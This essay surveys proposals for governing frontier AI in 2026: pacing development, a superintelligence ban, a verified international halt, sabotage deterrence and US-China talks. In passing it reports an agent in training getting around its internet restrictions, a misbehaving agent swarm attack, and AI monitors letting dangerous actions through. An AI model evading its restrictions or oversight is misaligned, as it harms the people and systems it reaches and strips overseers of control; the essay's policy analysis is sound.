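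Even visible threats can arrive faster than an agency can deal with them. Suppose four serious new threats appear each year and an agency can prepare responses to six. If AI progress doubled in speed and threats kept pace, eight would appear each year, and the agency's backlog would grow by two a year. If progress sped up tenfold, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, 34 threats would be without a prepared response after one year. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion should think such a backlog quite likely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most effects to arrive more slowly, because businesses take time to adopt AI.

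Finally, targeted measures work only if developers can carry them out. If a government orders a company to remove a dangerous ability, people there have to understand the model and control what happens to it. Ball sees almost no sign of strong recursion, in which AI would plan and build its successor by itself. Amodei is more worried than Ball that self-improvement could outpace people's understanding. METR found that fully autonomous contributions were still a minority at Anthropic, so people were apparently in charge there in October 2026. But AI was doing a fast-growing share of the company's research with only high-level supervision.

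### Slowing the frontier down

Pacing AI development would give safety work more time without stopping development. The idea became prominent on 28 July 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories argue that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

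The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't ask for a pause. The signatories wanted this ability to be international because a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem.

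*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes one way a coordinated slowdown could work. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its research and notify other developers, which would then pause related work too. This still depends on evidence of a specific danger, but the pause would extend beyond the company that found it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September by calling for a slowdown now. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

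- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which lets them check whether it keeps its promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

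Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than a general call for more time, though it depends on companies spending that time on safety.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed that the industry slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk expected that research wouldn't slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect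 people from misuse for a while but leave governments knowing even less about the strongest models.

By November, Amodei's answer to this kind of objection was legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a limit on computing power but proposes no figures. Mowshowitz likes many of the principles, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he worries that companies could meet the testing and risk-reporting requirements without becoming much safer. He also thinks the companies haven't given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

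### What the companies' own pauses showed

OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a much wider pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer.

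These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop dangerous work without waiting for its rivals. They also seem to have done OpenAI little harm, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the top models, less than eight weeks after announcing the September pause. But the pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to continue. Stopping work after something has visibly gone wrong is also much easier than slowing down while everything seems fine.

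Diario TI reports that Anthropic has since postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a small part of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The company also promised not to use a frontier-advancing model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei admits this is far less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. He describes both measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

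### Ball's case for AI-assisted research

Some critics of automated research want to ban using AI to improve AI. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that this would forfeit much of what makes AI safer. Every frontier company relies on AI to monitor its agents for misbehaviour, strengthen its computer security and study how models work. Progress that could help somebody misuse biology could also transform medicine. The weaknesses AI finds in software or encryption already existed, and a hostile state may already have known about them. Ball would instead require embedded evaluators, audits, strong security and disclosure of worrying incidents, even ones that did no damage.

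His argument works well against a complete ban but less well against a speed limit, because oversight can fall behind even with AI's help. Suppose an AI monitor misses one dangerous action in a hundred. If the agents it watches attempt 1,000 such actions a year, ten get through. If the company runs ten times as many agents, 100 get through, and each may do more harm because the agents are more capable. People could check the monitor's work, but they would need much more time to do it.

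Amodei's proposed waiting period would keep many of the benefits Ball wants to protect. During those 60 to 90 days, a company could still use the new model for safety work, and medical research could continue because the restriction covers only work on the next frontier models. However, Ball notes that research on alignment and interpretability (how models work inside) can also improve capabilities. A company could therefore describe much of its ordinary development as safety research, and an embedded evaluator would have to judge which work really is safety research.

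### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think slowing down isn't enough. Their September bill, described in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), would ban AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Sanders argues that letting companies build more advanced systems is irresponsible while their own leaders admit they are losing control.

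The bill would also ban "precursor characteristics" of superintelligence, which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying the system's own functions. This ban has the advantage of applying before anyone builds a superintelligence. But OpenAI had already put ChatGPT Agent in its high-risk category for biology in 2025, so the ban, read broadly, might cover products that people have used for over a year. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that supports a deal with China on AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pushing Congress to act but called for a more measured approach.

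The difficulty of defining superintelligence was also central to the debate between Tegmark and Ball. They discussed an October 2025 Future of Life Institute statement that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Ball can imagine a system that solves the great problems of mathematics, out-argues any lawyer and speeds up AI research without threatening humanity. He expects one by about 2030 and fears that a ban would cover it. He also argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, and that a ban would give an approved group a monopoly on that work.

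Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence. A company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough, as drug makers do. The builder of a nuclear reactor has to show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and can choose any design that achieves this. Ball answered that aviation regulators certify parts and procedures and don't ask anyone to prove that a plane won't crash. He also worried that interest groups could take over the regulator.

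Tegmark's version avoids the problem of definition, but it is really a strict licensing system. Reactor engineers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a frontier model. His standard would therefore amount to a ban on the most powerful systems until the science improves. Tegmark would probably welcome that, but Ball's worry about who gets to do the research in the meantime would still apply.

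### A verified international halt

MIRI wants governments to stop the AI race everywhere. In 2025, its researchers Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to be led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility open to monitoring.

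The low limit on chips makes it hard for somebody with a small hidden cluster to break the main rule, which limits training to 10^24 operations. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the training limit. That limit is also very strict. By the usual estimate, DeepSeek's famously cheap base model used about three times as many operations as it allows.

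Limits on compute become weaker as algorithms improve. If training efficiency tripled every year, a legal training run after four years could produce a model as capable as one that takes about 8 × 10^25 operations to train today. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods. This research is much harder to police than a data centre because a researcher may need only a laptop.

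Kapoor and Narayanan argue against this kind of control because, they say, AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium. That is true of copying a finished model, but less true of training a new one, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Inspectors could start with sales records and look for large data centres, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. Chips that have already been sold or smuggled would be harder to find.

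Inspectors would also have to check what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. A developer would hand over a history of its declared training, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check the history against the chips' records. They would need to inspect only a sample of the chips. If 1% of a data centre's chips had worked on a secret run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

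Records kept by AI chips could verify limits on large training runs fairly well, if the records are hard to fake. They would be much less useful for monitoring automated research, which can look like any other use of a finished model. Inspectors could measure how much computing power a company uses to run models, but they would need to see its code and instructions to know whether those models were designing a successor. They also couldn't tell from chip records whether the people in charge understand the result.

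The main drawback of a halt is losing whatever stronger AI might have achieved, including medical treatments that people need now. A halt would also give some governments extensive power over computing. MIRI's supporters answer that extinction would be far worse than either. That argument holds if their estimate of the danger is roughly right, but someone who shares Ball's view could reasonably reject a halt. A government that is unsure could first develop ways to verify a halt and decide later whether to pursue one.

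### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain AI development without a treaty. If one country tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, in the worst case, bomb data centres. Each country would expect this and hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argues that it already describes the situation between the great powers. The proposed strategy combines this deterrence with controls on chips and efforts to keep the American AI industry competitive.

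Threatening to strike a rival that goes too far with AI is attractive mainly because it requires little trust. But the country making the threat has to know when its rival has gone too far. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's permission, could estimate the acceleration there only roughly. A foreign intelligence agency would probably know less and might have to decide quickly. Waiting for proof could leave it too late to act, and acting on a false alarm might start a war over an ordinary product. Carrying out the threat would also mean striking first, whereas nuclear deterrence mostly threatens retaliation after an attack.

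Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spying to be fairly easy, because AI companies employ many people and have poor security against states. They also propose making escalation less dangerous by agreeing on what each side will do and building data centres far from cities. However, protecting a company's models from theft also makes it harder for rivals to see its research, so security improvements that are desirable for almost every other reason could make deterrence less stable.

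Roll Call quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If Chinese leaders believe him, they have more reason to sabotage an American project that seems close to success.

### Where the talks with China stand

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments described this in almost the same words, but the American statement used "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". The next exchange was due in November.

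The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer at each end. The channel is also limited because a government can pass on only what it knows, and a developer may be slow to notice what its own agents have done.

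Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). But the same day, Trump said he opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future (The Straits Times).

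Chips are a large part of the problem. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping such controls, which is reasonable from an American point of view. But a slowdown that preserves America's lead is much less attractive to China. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, dismissed his September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

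The United States could still slow down somewhat on its own. Diario TI reports that Amodei thinks American developers are sometimes six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months and both countries produce a new generation every four months. If a 90-day wait lengthened the American cycle to seven months, China would catch up after 21 months. That estimate is probably pessimistic, because Chinese developers also learn from American models and might slow down too. But if the lead were only three months, China would catch up after seven months.

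### Which alternatives leave a competitive market?

The table compares the four alternatives. Its last column is a judgement about competition among companies that train frontier models.

| | What it needs from China | What outsiders could verify | Effect on frontier competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing at first; similar limits once the American lead runs low | Delays to large training runs; with embedded evaluators, some internal use of models | Continues, at a slower pace |
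| Ban on superintelligence | A matching ban, or China could build it first | Large training runs, but only indirectly whether a system is superintelligent | Continues below the line; possibly an official monopoly above it |
| International halt | Inspections, a register of chips and an end to its own frontier training | Chips and large training runs well, research badly | Ends |
| Deterrence | Belief that the United States would strike, and restraint over false alarms | Large data centres; the rest depends on spying | Continues until a company gets close to the forbidden point |

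Pacing is easiest to combine with competition when the same rule binds every frontier developer. The SAFE Act's limits on the growth of capabilities would be one way to do this. A slowdown that companies arrange among themselves is much riskier for the market, because it could protect the leaders and would face the antitrust problem. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition as a protection against concentrated power and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Diario TI, though, OpenAI would have companies agree on the standards and gives the government no specific role.

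Even during a halt, companies could compete on the price and reliability of services based on existing models, and on how well they fit AI into hospitals or offices. But nobody could overtake the leader by training a better model, so the companies ahead when the halt began might stay ahead until it ended. A government could limit this advantage by making them license their models to rivals.

Deterrence might suddenly end competition between AI companies. If one company came close to the point where China would attack, the American government would have a strong reason to take it over, and perhaps to merge the others into a single national project. China might see that project as an even clearer bid for dominance.
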